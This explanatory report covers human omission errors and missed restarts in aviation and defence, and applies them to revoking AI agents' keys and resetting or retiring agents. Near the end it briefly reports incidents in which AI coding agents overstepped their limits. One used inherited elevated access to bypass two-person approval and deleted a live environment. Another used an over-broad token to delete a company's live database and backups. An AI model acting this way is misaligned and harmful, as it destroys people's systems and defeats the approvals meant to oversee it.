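Li and colleagues tested this prediction with a simulated doughnut machine. Participants worked through five compartments in a fixed order, entering the dough, shapes, frosting and so on. Each compartment went blank when they finished it, so the screen didn't show their progress. They then clicked a button to make the doughnuts, read a short completion message and dismissed it. The last step was to clean the machine with one more click. After that they turned to a second computer, at a right angle to the first, to fetch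 the next order.

Each participant filled 11 orders. During eight of them, the screen switched without warning to mental arithmetic for 75 seconds, four times just before the cleaning step and four times at an earlier point. The analysis covers 31 people and excludes two who never cleaned the machine, since they may not have understood that they had to.

The second experiment, with 34 people in the analysis, required cleaning on only a third of the orders. At the start of those orders, participants had to click to acknowledge a message that there was gunk in the machine and that they should clean it afterwards. They left out about 27% of the required cleanings. The table also shows how often participants in each experiment went to the wrong step in the middle of the procedure.

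| Share of occasions with an error | Interruption just before the step | Interruption earlier | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleaning left out, first experiment** | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| **Wrong middle step, first experiment** | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| **Cleaning left out, second experiment** | 41.2% | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| **Wrong middle step, second experiment** | 48.5% | 0% | 0.9% |

The prediction held in both experiments. Interruptions just before the cleaning step led to many more omissions, while earlier ones made no reliable difference. Interruptions also disrupted the middle of the procedure. Without any interruption (right-hand column), participants almost never lost their place in the middle, but they forgot to clean the machine about once in 12 orders in the first experiment and nearly once in four in the second.

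Participants sometimes forgot to press the selector button that activated a compartment before they used it. Contrary to the model, interruptions just before this step did not make the error more common. Li and colleagues suggest that people don't link such steps to the ones around them, because the device requires them but they aren't part of making doughnuts, and that people have to recall them deliberately. An engineer might well think of a temporary key the same way, as something the accounting system requires that has little to do with refunds.

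The second experiment is closer to the engineer's situation because only some orders required cleaning, just as only some of the agent's jobs need a temporary key. But it can't show exactly why omissions rose, because participants had less practice at cleaning and also had to remember throughout each order whether it needed cleaning, which Li and colleagues compare to a prospective memory task. Participants also cleaned the machine on about 11% of the orders that didn't require it. The exact percentages are uncertain because each person had only two orders for each type of interruption.

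The activation model and Byrne and Bovair's account may be compatible. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* presents a computer simulation that combines spreading activation, decay and deliberate rehearsal. The simulation reproduced both the effect of an interruption on post-completion errors in a stock-trading task and the combined effect of capacity and load in Byrne and Bovair's game. These results are encouraging, though it's easier to build a model that reproduces known results than one that predicts new ones.

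### Short interruptions and unfinished tasks

An interruption can be much shorter than 75 seconds and still make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps, one for each letter of UNRAVEL, in order. Each step called for a different judgement about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, for instance, the students had to decide whether a character was underlined or in italics. After L they went back to U. About every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a few characters.

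Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average and tripled the rate at which students went to the wrong step next. Typing two took 2.8 seconds and doubled it. The students had lost track of their place but hadn't become generally inattentive, since their judgements within each step were as accurate as before. The task was deliberately confusing, with the material for all seven steps on every screen, and most office procedures leave more traces of what a person has already done. Even so, reading a chat message interrupts someone for about as long as typing the four characters did.

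After a longer interruption, people may fail to return to the task at all. Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions create prospective memory tasks*, argue that anyone who breaks off a task acquires a new intention to resume it later. From accident reports and diaries of everyday lapses, they identified several reasons why this intention is easily forgotten. The interruption is often so abrupt that the person never explicitly decides to come back. When it ends, the person has to attend to other work before stopping to think about what was unfinished, and there may be nothing in view as a reminder.

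In their experiment, a computer interrupted participants in the middle of a task and then moved them on to new tasks without mentioning the old one. Participants often forgot to go back. They did significantly better with a short pause or a reminder when the interruption began, or with a pause or an explicit cue when it ended. A pause alone gave them no new information, so presumably they used the time to form the intention to return or to check for unfinished work. An engineer whose phone rings while the revocation page is open could likewise pause before answering to think "revoke the key after this call".

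Habit can also make a person skip a step without any interruption. Psychologists call it habit capture when someone means to depart from a familiar routine but slips back into it. For example, a pilot given a different departure route that begins like the usual one may fly the usual one instead. Sugimori and Kusumi (2009) traced 16% of programmers' failures to carry out intentions to intruding habits. Most of the support agent's jobs need no temporary key, so the engineer is used to reading the result and closing the ticket. The refund report starts the same way, so the engineer may close that ticket too before thinking of the key.

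### What prevents the error

Two later experiments, both summarised by Li and colleagues, used Byrne and Bovair's game to look for remedies. In 2008, Phillip Chung and Michael Byrne compared two visual cues for switching off the tracker. A cue that appeared just before the step eliminated the error, but a static cue that appeared earlier in the task had no reliable effect. The message about gunk in the doughnut machine also came early, and participants had even clicked to acknowledge it. These results suggest that companies can't rely on a line at the top of the ticket to get the engineer to revoke the key afterwards.

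Byrne and Elizabeth Davis had tried to change the players' motivation in 2006. Some players received praise for good performance, some heard about their poor performance and some went through retraining. Errors fell in every group over the sessions, but none of these measures did better than practice alone, and practice didn't eliminate the error. It disappeared only when the game was redesigned so that players had to switch off the tracker before they could complete the task. Some bank machines likewise return the card before they dispense the cash.

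A redesign is sometimes too expensive, as it would be for the track switches in railway yards. Conductors should report the positions of these switches to the yardmaster once they have put a train together. If they forget, another crew may run through a switch set the wrong way and damage it, and a later train may derail there. McDonald (2014), in *A behavioral intervention for reducing post-completion errors in a safety-critical system*, tested a change in how conductors receive their work instead. Twenty-eight undergraduates carried out yard tasks in a simulator on two days. On one day they got all their assignments at the start, and on the other they got one at a time and had to ask the experimenter, who played the yardmaster, for the next.

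The students left out the switch report on 69% of tasks when they had all the assignments and on 24% when they had to ask for the next one. McDonald argues that asking for work reminds students to report the switches because the two acts are similar and directed at the same person. Many students asked for the next assignment before reporting the switches and then remembered to report them. This is hard to reconcile with Byrne and Bovair's account, in which a step that has dropped out of working memory should be lost for good.

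The participants were beginners who did at most four tasks a day, so the rates would probably be different for working conductors. The order of the two days may also matter. Students who had to ask for assignments on the first day left out 7% of reports that day, while those who had to ask only on the second day left out 42% that day. The difference in benefit could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the method may work less well on people who have got used to skipping the report.

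The company could try something similar by having engineers ask a colleague for each temporary key. A request for a new key would be a natural moment to remember the old one. But no request follows an engineer's last key, so nothing would prompt anyone to revoke it. If the engineer rarely needs such keys, each one could stay active for months.

### Revoking the key before accepting the report

The refund report shows how a company might apply the more effective remedy. The table lists the steps in the usual order and in a revised order, with the vulnerable step in bold.

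| Step | Usual order | Revised order |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The engineer creates the key and gives it to the agent | The engineer creates the key and gives it to the agent |
| **2** | The agent gathers the figures and writes the report | The agent gathers the figures, writes the report and saves it in a locked folder |
| **3** | The agent delivers the report | The agent announces that the report is ready |
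| **4** | The engineer reads the report and accepts it | The engineer revokes the key, which unlocks the folder |
| **5** | **The engineer revokes the key** | The engineer reads the report and accepts it |

In the usual order, the engineer has everything the job was meant to produce by the end of step 4. The manager who asked for the figures is waiting, so the obvious next thing to do is to send them.

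The agent may take an hour over step 2, and the engineer will do other work in the meantime. The doughnut experiments suggest that this wait need not be harmful in itself, because the agent's message brings the engineer back before the vulnerable step. A phone call between steps 4 and 5 is more dangerous. However, the interruptions in those experiments lasted 75 seconds, and participants carried out every step themselves. When an agent does most of the work, the engineer performs fewer steps that could prompt the next one. None of these studies tested a procedure that a person shares with an agent, so the real omission rate could well be higher than in the laboratory.

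In the revised order, the engineer can't get the report without revoking the key, just as a customer can't get the cash without taking back the card. The engineer can still forget to revoke the key, but will notice as soon as they try to open the folder.

The lock on the folder is essential because an engineer who can read a full draft before revoking the key has already met the goal, which makes revocation a post-completion step again, whatever the written procedure says. An engineer in a hurry might get round the lock by asking the agent to paste the report into the chat, so the agent must not be able to release it either. A program could unlock the folder only when the accounting system rejects the key, which would make the lock an interlock. This would be safer than asking a colleague to check the key before handing over the report, because the colleague might forget.

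The drawback of the new order is that if the engineer opens the report and finds a mistake, the agent no longer has access to the accounts, so the engineer has to create another key and repeat the steps. The agent could avoid some of this by keeping a copy of the figures it used, but then accounting data would stay in its files after the key was gone, and somebody would have to remember to delete it. Creating an occasional second key is probably the smaller nuisance for a quarterly report, but if a job went through ten drafts in an afternoon, engineers would soon look for a way round the procedure.

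### Resets with no step before them

The monthly restart is a different kind of problem because no procedure leads up to it. An engineer who should restart the support agent on the first Monday of the month has no earlier step to bring it to mind, and a designer has no second-to-last step at which to show a cue. The company also can't put the restart before the goal, as it did with the revocation, because there is always another ticket and the support agent never finishes its work.

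The theory may still apply even though the remedy doesn't. In *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, Trafton and Harrison (2023) extended the activation model to prospective memory and fitted it to data from Einstein and McDaniel's original experiment, though that experiment took place within a single session.

The findings on final steps apply again once the engineer has begun the monthly job. Suppose it consists of restarting the agent, deleting scheduled jobs it no longer needs and revoking old keys. The work will look finished when the agent comes back online and starts answering tickets, so the engineer is less likely to leave anything out if they restart the agent last.

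## Missed restarts and maintenance omissions in other systems

Like the monthly restart, many aircraft maintenance jobs have to be done on schedule even when the equipment seems to be working, so researchers have had many chances to study how people miss them. Official reports and news coverage also describe what happened when a few other machines that needed periodic restarts didn't get them.

### How often maintenance workers leave something out

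In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason names four stages at which a person can miss an action. They may disregard the need for it while planning, forget the intention before the time comes, leave the action out while carrying out the plan, or fail to notice afterwards that it is missing. The first three roughly match the stages of prospective memory. The fourth adds a chance to recover. An engineer who forgets to restart an agent on Monday could still catch the mistake on Tuesday by checking how long it has been running.

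James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, argued that omissions are probably the most common type of error because they can begin at any of these stages. Other types of error can also begin at several stages, so the argument is a little loose and the figures matter more.

The best-known figures come from an analysis of 122 maintenance errors at a major airline over three years. Omissions made up 56% of them, incorrect installations 30%, wrong parts 8% and other errors 6%. These figures are mostly cited second-hand, in textbooks and training material. *Error due to Individual Practices and Habits* (2019) credits the analysis to Reason, but it is a blog post and therefore weak evidence for the exact percentages.

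Other counts rank a different error first. SKYbrary's *Maintenance Error* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety reference, cites British data in which installation errors are the most common, at 39%. The counts may differ partly because they classify the same errors differently. A mechanic who fits a part without its sealing ring has made both an installation error and an omission, and Reason described omissions during installation or reassembly as the largest single class of maintenance error.

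The 56% figure is a share of recorded errors. It doesn't measure how likely a mechanic is to forget something, because it doesn't count the jobs mechanics did correctly. Hobbs (2008), in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, notes that precise statistics are unavailable and that the great majority of maintenance errors probably have no consequences. The International Federation of Airworthiness regards failure to follow procedures as the biggest threat in maintenance, and some of those failures may be deliberate omissions rather than lapses.

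Hobbs distinguishes unscheduled repairs, which often require diagnosis and specialised knowledge, from scheduled jobs, which are familiar. Experienced workers rarely get scheduled jobs wrong through ignorance, and their remaining errors tend to be failures of teamwork or absent-minded mistakes such as forgetting to install a component. A monthly restart is a scheduled job, so once engineers know the routine, training them to understand the agent better would probably prevent few omissions.

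In 1983, a small omission in routine maintenance caused an Eastern Airlines flight from Miami to the Bahamas to lose power in all three engines. The airline had begun removing and inspecting a metal detector in each engine after every 22 hours of operation, whenever the aircraft spent the night at one of its maintenance stations. Before this flight, workers reinstalled all three detectors without their sealing rings, and the oil leaked out after takeoff. The crew shut down one engine as a precaution, and then the other two failed. They restarted the first engine at about 4,000 feet and landed with no injuries to the 172 people on board.

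Having three engines normally protects an aircraft against the failure of one, but here the same routine had caused the same fault in all three. A company could have a similar problem if one engineer restarts all its agents on the same day, because a single lapse would leave every agent overdue for a restart.

### Scoring a monthly restart

In *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, Reason (2002) aims to use the features of a task's steps to predict which ones people will leave out. The table applies eight of these features to the support agent's restart on the first Monday of the month.

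| Feature that makes a step easy to omit | Does the monthly restart have it? |
|---|---|
| **The step involves many items** | Only if it includes checking old jobs and keys |
| **No earlier step leads to it** | Yes |
| **It repeats a similar step** | Only if the engineer restarts several agents in a row |
| **It comes after the main goal** | No, because the agent's work has no end |
| **The object of the step is out of sight** | Yes, because the agent runs on a server |
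| **It follows an interruption** | Sometimes, since tickets arrive all day |
| **It departs from a habit** | Yes, because on other days the engineer leaves the agent alone |
| **The signal for it is weak** | Yes, because the only signal is the date |

The restart has four of the features outright and could easily have three more. It escapes only the one behind post-completion errors.

Reason tested this approach on photocopying. Ninety-five people rated 15 possible omissions, and leaving the last original in the machine came out as the most common, as Reason had predicted from the features. This was a fairly easy test, because nearly everyone who has used a photocopier knows about that error. The features also have no weights, so a step with four of them isn't twice as easy to forget as a step with two. But the table is useful for comparing ways of doing the same job. If the engineer restarted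 the agent as part of installing each month's software update, an earlier step would lead to the restart and the signal would be stronger.

### The Los Angeles radio failure of 2004

On 14 September 2004, air traffic controllers in Palmdale, California, lost radio contact with the aircraft they were directing because nobody had restarted a computer system. Their centre handled high-altitude traffic over about 178,000 square miles, including southern California and most of Arizona and Nevada. The controllers spoke to pilots and other centres through the Voice Switching and Control System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had used in its 21 regional centres since the mid-1990s.

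The Los Angeles Times' *Human Errors Silenced Airports* traces the problem to an upgrade about a year earlier, when the FAA replaced the system's original computers with Dell machines running Microsoft software. The FAA then discovered, first in Atlanta, that the upgraded system would shut down unless someone reset it periodically. While it worked on a fix, the FAA required technicians to reset the system by hand every 30 days, which officials compared to rebooting a personal computer. By September 2004, only the Seattle centre had the corrected software.

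Technicians at Palmdale missed a reset, and at about 4:30 p.m. the system shut down. A union official told the Los Angeles Times, in *System Failure Snarls Air Traffic in the Southland*, that the backup came on "for a couple of minutes, and then it failed too." Controllers could see on radar that aircraft were approaching each other but could not warn the pilots. Some used their own mobile phones to call other centres, which gradually took over the flights.

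In the first 15 minutes, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at least five times. The union official, Hamid Ghaffari, reviewed the radar recordings and described the two worst cases. In one, a small jet and a UPS cargo aircraft came within two miles of each other at 35,000 feet, 100 feet apart in altitude. The UPS pilot climbed after an alert from the collision-avoidance equipment. In the other, a chartered jet passed within a mile of a Northwest airliner and about 900 feet below it. The rules required nearly six miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically.

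The radios came back at about 8:15 p.m., after the failure had disrupted some 800 flights. The FAA said it would install a warning that would appear well before any future shutdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Probe Radio Failure*, the agency also planned to give the other 20 centres the corrected software within a month.

Accounts of the evening differ. The first reports said that the radio and radar both failed at 4:40, but officials said the next day that the radar had kept working. Reports of how long the radio was out range from "nearly three hours" to three and a half. Ghaffari told The Herald, in *Air traffic control blackout causes close calls in skies*, that two of the incidents were near mid-air collisions, but an FAA spokesman said that none met the agency's definition of one.

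The accounts disagree most about the backup. The FAA said it "was not configured properly", and officials blamed a technician. Broersma's *Microsoft server crash nearly causes 800-plane pile-up* (2004) cites a newspaper report that the cause was a software failure. Nearly two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Fail-Safe Fails* said the misconfigured equipment was backup generators. That article was mainly about a power failure at the same centre, in which generators played a part, so the writers may have confused the two events.

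### The 49.7-day limit

Ray Baggett of the technicians' union told the Los Angeles Times that the Microsoft software contained a clock designed to shut the system down after 49.7 days, before it became overloaded with data. The figure suggests a different explanation. Computers often measure time by counting milliseconds since they started, and a 32-bit counter can hold 2³² different values before it returns to zero. That takes

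2³² ms = 4,294,967,296 ms ÷ 86,400,000 ms per day ≈ 49.71 days.

Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A data overload would depend on how busy the controllers were, so there would be no reason for it to occur after exactly this time. The designers might still have programmed the system to shut down before the counter ran out. Software analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times preferred a shutdown to a system that kept running and perhaps gave controllers wrong information.

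If the counter started when the technicians last reset the system and reached its limit at 4:30 p.m. on 14 September, that reset took place at about 11:30 p.m. on 26 July. The next reset was due by 25 August, so the system ran for almost 20 days past the deadline.

### Why the technicians missed the reset

The evidence does not show that anyone at Palmdale simply forgot. The FAA said a technician had failed to perform the required maintenance, and according to The New York Sun's *Computer Glitch Leads to Havoc in the Skies*, it added that its procedures would have prevented the problems. This doesn't explain why the maintenance was missed. The technicians' union said the employee had not received proper training. Both had an interest in their version, because the FAA had installed a system with a known defect and the union was defending a member who faced discipline.

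A controller in Seattle offered another explanation. Cox (2004), in *more on LA ATC Failure*, repeats a rumour that technicians had reset the system at the beginning of August and put off the September reset until the end of the month. This can't be quite right if the limit was 49.7 days, because a system reset on 1 August would have kept running until 19 September. But Cox's underlying point is sound, because someone who reads "every 30 days" as "once a month" can reset a system on the first day of one month and the last day of the next, almost 60 days later.

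The software company's schedule has a milder form of this problem. The first Mondays of successive months are either 28 or 35 days apart, so an engineer who never misses one would still break a 30-day rule several times a year.

Cox also explains why technicians might have wanted to postpone a reset. While the main system was restarting, the centre had to rely on the backup, which could not run the whole control room. Technicians therefore usually reset the system at night, when there was little traffic. This reduced the disruption, but it also meant that they tested the backup only in light traffic, and not even then if they missed a reset.

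An engineer who restarts the support agent on a quiet Sunday night makes the same tradeoff. Customers hardly notice, but nobody learns whether the staff could handle a Monday's tickets if the agent failed.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the battery had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

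After the Patriot's radar first detected a missile, its computer predicted where the missile would be next and limited the radar's search to that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time since the computer had started. The computer counted this time in tenths of a second as a whole number, then converted the count to a decimal number. Because its registers held only 24 bits, the conversion lost a tiny amount of precision, and the resulting error grew in proportion to the running time.

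| Hours of continuous running | Error in the calculated time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| **8** | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| **20** | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| **100** | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours, the shift reached half the range gate, and the radar no longer found the target. Switching the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

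On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. The error was proportional to time, so officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit with one multiplication, but they did not. They assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours. They changed the software, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. They did not specify how long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

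As far as GAO's account shows, the crew did not forget a scheduled restart, because nobody had given them a schedule. The same message could have included an instruction to restart every few hours, which would have reached them several days before the new software did.

The Army's assumption had some basis in how the Patriot was meant to be used. Its designers expected crews in Europe to run it for only a few hours at each location, then move to avoid detection. Crews would presumably have switched the system off for each move, resetting the clock without knowing that it needed resetting. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions, so the clock was no longer reset by chance.

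A company can also lose a reset without noticing when it changes where an agent runs. An engineer might first try out a support agent on a laptop that they shut down every evening, then move it to a server that stays on. If the nightly shutdown had been stopping forgotten background scripts, nobody may realise this until the scripts start to accumulate. The person who moves the agent is in the best position to ask which resets happened automatically in the old setup.

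### Power cycles on the Boeing 787

With the Boeing 787 airliner, the need for restarts came to light before any accident that the FAA reported. The Federal Register (2015) carries the first of several FAA orders on the subject. Boeing had found in laboratory testing that a counter in the software controlling each generator would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put that control unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started together, they would all do so together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, even in flight. (A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second would overflow after 248.6 days, so this was probably the same type of fault as in the Los Angeles radios.)

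The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power on every 787 at least once every 120 days. It estimated that each shutdown would take an hour of work and cost $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software that would end the need for these shutdowns. Boeing had issued instructions in December 2015 for installing that software, but the FAA's deadline was November 2019. An airline could therefore have kept relying on manual shutdowns for almost four years after a better remedy existed.

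*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, an FAA proposal published in January 2020, mentions a report that all three flight control modules on a Boeing aircraft might reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power. Since 2016, airlines had been required to repeatedly restart either the whole aircraft or just those modules.

The other fault concerned a function that checks whether flight data are out of date. Boeing reported that the aircraft might lose this function after 51 days, and in March 2020 the FAA ordered regular power cycles to prevent that. The function might fail without warning. If a network switch also failed, both pilots could see a wrong airspeed or altitude presented as valid.

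The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) states that until then no rule had required airlines to restart the whole aircraft every 51 days or less. This seems odd next to the 22-day rule, but an airline could comply with that one by restarting only the flight control modules, which presumably left the data-checking function running. The support agent poses the same problem when a restart of its program leaves an old background script running. A record that says only "restarted on Monday" would not reveal this. (The notification also equates 51 days with 1,000 hours, although 51 days is 1,224 hours. An airline that scheduled by the wrong figure would at least have erred on the safe side.)

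None of these orders describes an airline forgetting a required restart. The orders on the generator and data-checking faults describe a need for restarts that had gone unrecognised until Boeing reported it. Boeing told airlines about the 51-day fault on 18 January 2020, so before then mechanics had no planned restart to forget.

### How many missed restarts a schedule allows

The generator rule, unlike the one in Los Angeles, allowed for one missed shutdown because its interval was less than half the time to failure. If an airline missed one shutdown and did the next on time, the aircraft would have run for 240 days, still under the limit of 248. After one missed 30-day reset, the radio system would have had to run for 60 days, but it stopped after 49.7. In general, if a machine fails after *L* days, a schedule allows for *n* consecutive omissions only if the interval is shorter than *L*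 ÷ (*n* + 1). For the radios, a reset every 24 days would have allowed for one omission.

This calculation requires a known limit, which the support agent probably doesn't have. Its drift may get worse gradually or not at all, and an unused payment key is a risk from the moment the agent stops needing it. The company can still shorten the interval so that one omission leaves the agent overdue for less time, but it can't calculate a safe margin.

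The consequences of a missed restart differ as well. Everyone at Palmdale soon knew something was wrong because the radio system stopped working, whereas an overdue agent can go on answering tickets for months. Investigators study a missed restart that nearly causes a collision but have no reason to study one that does no visible harm, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often operators miss restarts.

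### Different causes need different remedies

The cases suggest that the right fix for an overdue agent depends on why the restart was missed. If the omission was a lapse, a better cue might have helped. If a new engineer had the task on a list but didn't understand what it involved, as the union said of the technician at Palmdale, they needed training, because a reminder would only have repeated an instruction they couldn't follow. If the instructions said "restart regularly", they were too vague, like the Army's message about very long run times, and somebody should have chosen an interval and written it down.

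A company that asks only who was responsible may miss these differences. After the Los Angeles failure, the union's president said the FAA had assured members of Congress that it would hold the technician and a supervisor accountable. Reason warns against assuming that a serious outcome came from an equally serious error, because the outcome depends mostly on the circumstances. At Palmdale, the circumstances included a backup that did not work and a main system that stopped without adequate warning.

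They also included a defect that the FAA had known about for more than a year. Relying on a manual reset was reasonable while engineers prepared a fix, but it made radio contact over a large part of the western United States depend on a technician's routine. Each successful reset also made the arrangement look adequate. If the software company restarts its agent every month because the agent leaves background scripts running, it should record that reason beside the task and make someone responsible for fixing the scripts. Otherwise, the engineers who inherit the task may treat the restart as routine maintenance and put it off.

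## Agents that nobody is assigned to reset

Some agents don't get reset because nobody has the job, not because somebody forgot. Even an engineer who takes over a monthly restart without knowing the reason for it has the restart on a list, but these agents aren't on anyone's list.

Suppose the software company's sales team builds an agent in an afternoon to chase late invoices. The team gives it a key to the customer database but doesn't tell the engineers, so it never gets onto their restart list. Or the engineers know about the agent, but the one who looks after it resigns and nobody takes over. Or the agent has an owner, but the owner and the security team each assume the other deals with keys.

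### Permissions that outlive their purpose

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents. One kind, called overextension of delegated authority, covers permissions that stay in force after the original conditions have changed, without anyone renewing, narrowing or withdrawing them. It appeared in 44 incidents, about 6% of the total, and in 28 of those the agent was working largely by itself.

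One example is an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. The coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The mistake was letting the agent inherit access that the engineer presumably still needed, rather than failing to revoke an old permission.

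In another incident, the owners of more than 20,000 GitHub repositories had made them private or deleted them, but this didn't remove the cached copies. Microsoft's Copilot could still return content from those copies, including keys.

Wang and colleagues discuss, under a different heading, a case that comes closer to a missed revocation. A coding agent doing routine work in a test environment deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups, in about nine seconds. It used a token issued for managing web domains that also gave control over live data. If someone had revoked the token after the domain work, the agent could not have used it. But that work may have been ongoing, in which case the token needed narrower permissions rather than an end date.

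These incidents are good evidence that old or borrowed permissions do damage, but not of how often it happens, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, failures that nobody noticed rarely get into public databases. The sales team's agent could keep its key for years without appearing in one. Incident reports also seldom include whether somebody had meant to withdraw a permission and forgot.

### What companies report about ownership

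Most of the survey data on who looks after agents come from three surveys of IT and security professionals published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association. In each case, a company that sells security products for AI agents paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

| Sponsor | Responses | Date of survey | A main result on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Token Security** | 418 | January 2026 | 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |
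| **Aembit** | 228 | January 2026 | 9% say that nobody clearly owns agents' identity and access |
| **Zenity** | 445 | September and November 2025 | 15% say that at least 76% of their agents have a defined owner |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which presents the survey of 418, found that organisations take more care at the start of an agent's life than at the end. While 59% clearly document what their agents are for and 68% review permissions, only 19% are highly confident that they fully retire agents they no longer need. In the sponsor's commentary, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, Simko (2026) adds that 52% have a defined process for creating agents and 21% have one for retiring them.

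This gap exists because a new agent can't do anything until somebody gives it access, so the people who want it have a reason to follow the process. When they stop needing it, nothing they want depends on removing it. This is much like leaving a bank card in the machine, except that the person who should remove the agent may have moved to another department.

The 21% figure doesn't measure the share of agents that get retired. A small company might switch off every agent it stops using without having a formal process, and a large one might have a process that nobody follows.

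In the same survey, 82% of respondents said they had discovered a previously unknown agent during the past year, and half of those said it had happened more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in its press release that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but the agents that respondents reported are no longer unknown. Before they were discovered, only the people who created them could have arranged a reset.

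In the survey of 228 respondents reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 28% said the security team was mainly responsible for how agents log in and what they can reach. Development or engineering was named by 21%, IT by 19%, and identity specialists by 9%. Another 9% said there was no clear owner. That figure probably understates the problem, because naming a department doesn't identify the person who will revoke a particular key.

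In the Zenity survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 34% of respondents said that only 26–50% of their agents had a defined owner. At least half of the agents in those organisations therefore had none. These figures are respondents' estimates, which can't include agents they don't know about.

Baron's survey also shows why an agent can keep running after someone leaves. In the survey, 43% of organisations had agents that used a shared account and 31% had agents that used a human user's account, though organisations could report more than one arrangement. If the support agent uses an engineer's own account, it will probably stop when the company closes that account after the engineer leaves. If it uses a shared account, the engineer's departure won't stop it. Security specialists have good reasons to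 dislike agents using a person's account, but a company that gives every agent its own account should check whether it is also removing something that would have shut agents down by accident.

### Credentials that people leave alone on purpose

Rotating a credential means replacing it and cancelling the old one, so rotating it regularly resets the agent's access on a schedule. Baron found that 20% of respondents rotate agents' credentials continuously or at every use, 17% daily or weekly, and 21% monthly or less often. Another 9% rarely or never do it, and 33% did not know.

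Respondents who don't know the schedule may work at a company without one, or may have a job that doesn't involve it. Some may have had no agents to manage, since 18% of the survey's respondents reported using none. The answers also don't distinguish engineers who forgot a rotation from those who decided against it.

Some people choose not to reset an agent. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* describes a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 92% of organisations did not rotate machine credentials every 90 days. SANS says they often fear that a new credential will break a service and cause downtime. The figure covers machine accounts of all kinds, most of them unrelated to AI agents, but the same fear applies to agents and is probably worse when an agent has no owner. A security engineer who finds the sales team's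 agent after its creator has left can't easily tell what will stop working if they cancel its key, so the safest choice that day is to leave the key active.

People can be slow to revoke access even when something prompts them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) reports on a survey commissioned by Oasis Security, another vendor, in which 24% of organisations said they take more than a day to rotate or revoke a credential that may have leaked. A suspected leak is a strong reminder, so forgetting probably doesn't explain most of this delay. More than 16% said they do not track the creation of new AI-related identities at all, so they can hardly schedule rotation for those credentials.

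### Agents that have not run for months

Measuring agents directly avoids some of the problems with surveys. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the vendor Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days.

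A dormant agent can still be dangerous. About a quarter of the dormant agents in the analysis could be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without checking who sent the request. Of all the agents analyzed, 19% had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired. Restarting an agent like this every week would achieve little. Revoking its access or retiring it would be more useful.

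Some of the idle agents were working as intended, because they run only once a quarter. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so a healthy quarterly agent looks dormant by the 60-day test for the last 31 days. If run dates were spread evenly over the quarter, only about 34% of agents would look dormant at any moment, even if all of them were quarterly. Quarterly schedules therefore can't easily explain the full 76%, unless many agents run on the same day and Arrakis checked late in the cycle. They can't explain the 44% at all, although agents that prepare annual accounts or wait for rare emergencies might.

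Arrakis's chief executive said that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it." This is plausible, but a record of when an agent last ran does not show why it is still there. Its owner might have forgotten it, never had the job of removing it, or kept it in case the project restarts. Arrakis's customers may also differ from other companies, and Arrakis, as a vendor, has an interest in reporting a high figure.

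Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* gives a similar number for simpler systems. In its customers' environments, 65.4% of chatbots with access to company systems had never been used, and their access was still active. These chatbots act only when someone types a prompt, so most are not long-running agents, but they show how easily people can create something with access and then lose interest in it.

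### No direct count of missed resets

The surveys and measurements above cover policies, credentials and idle time. A search found no studies that directly measure how often people miss scheduled resets of AI agents.

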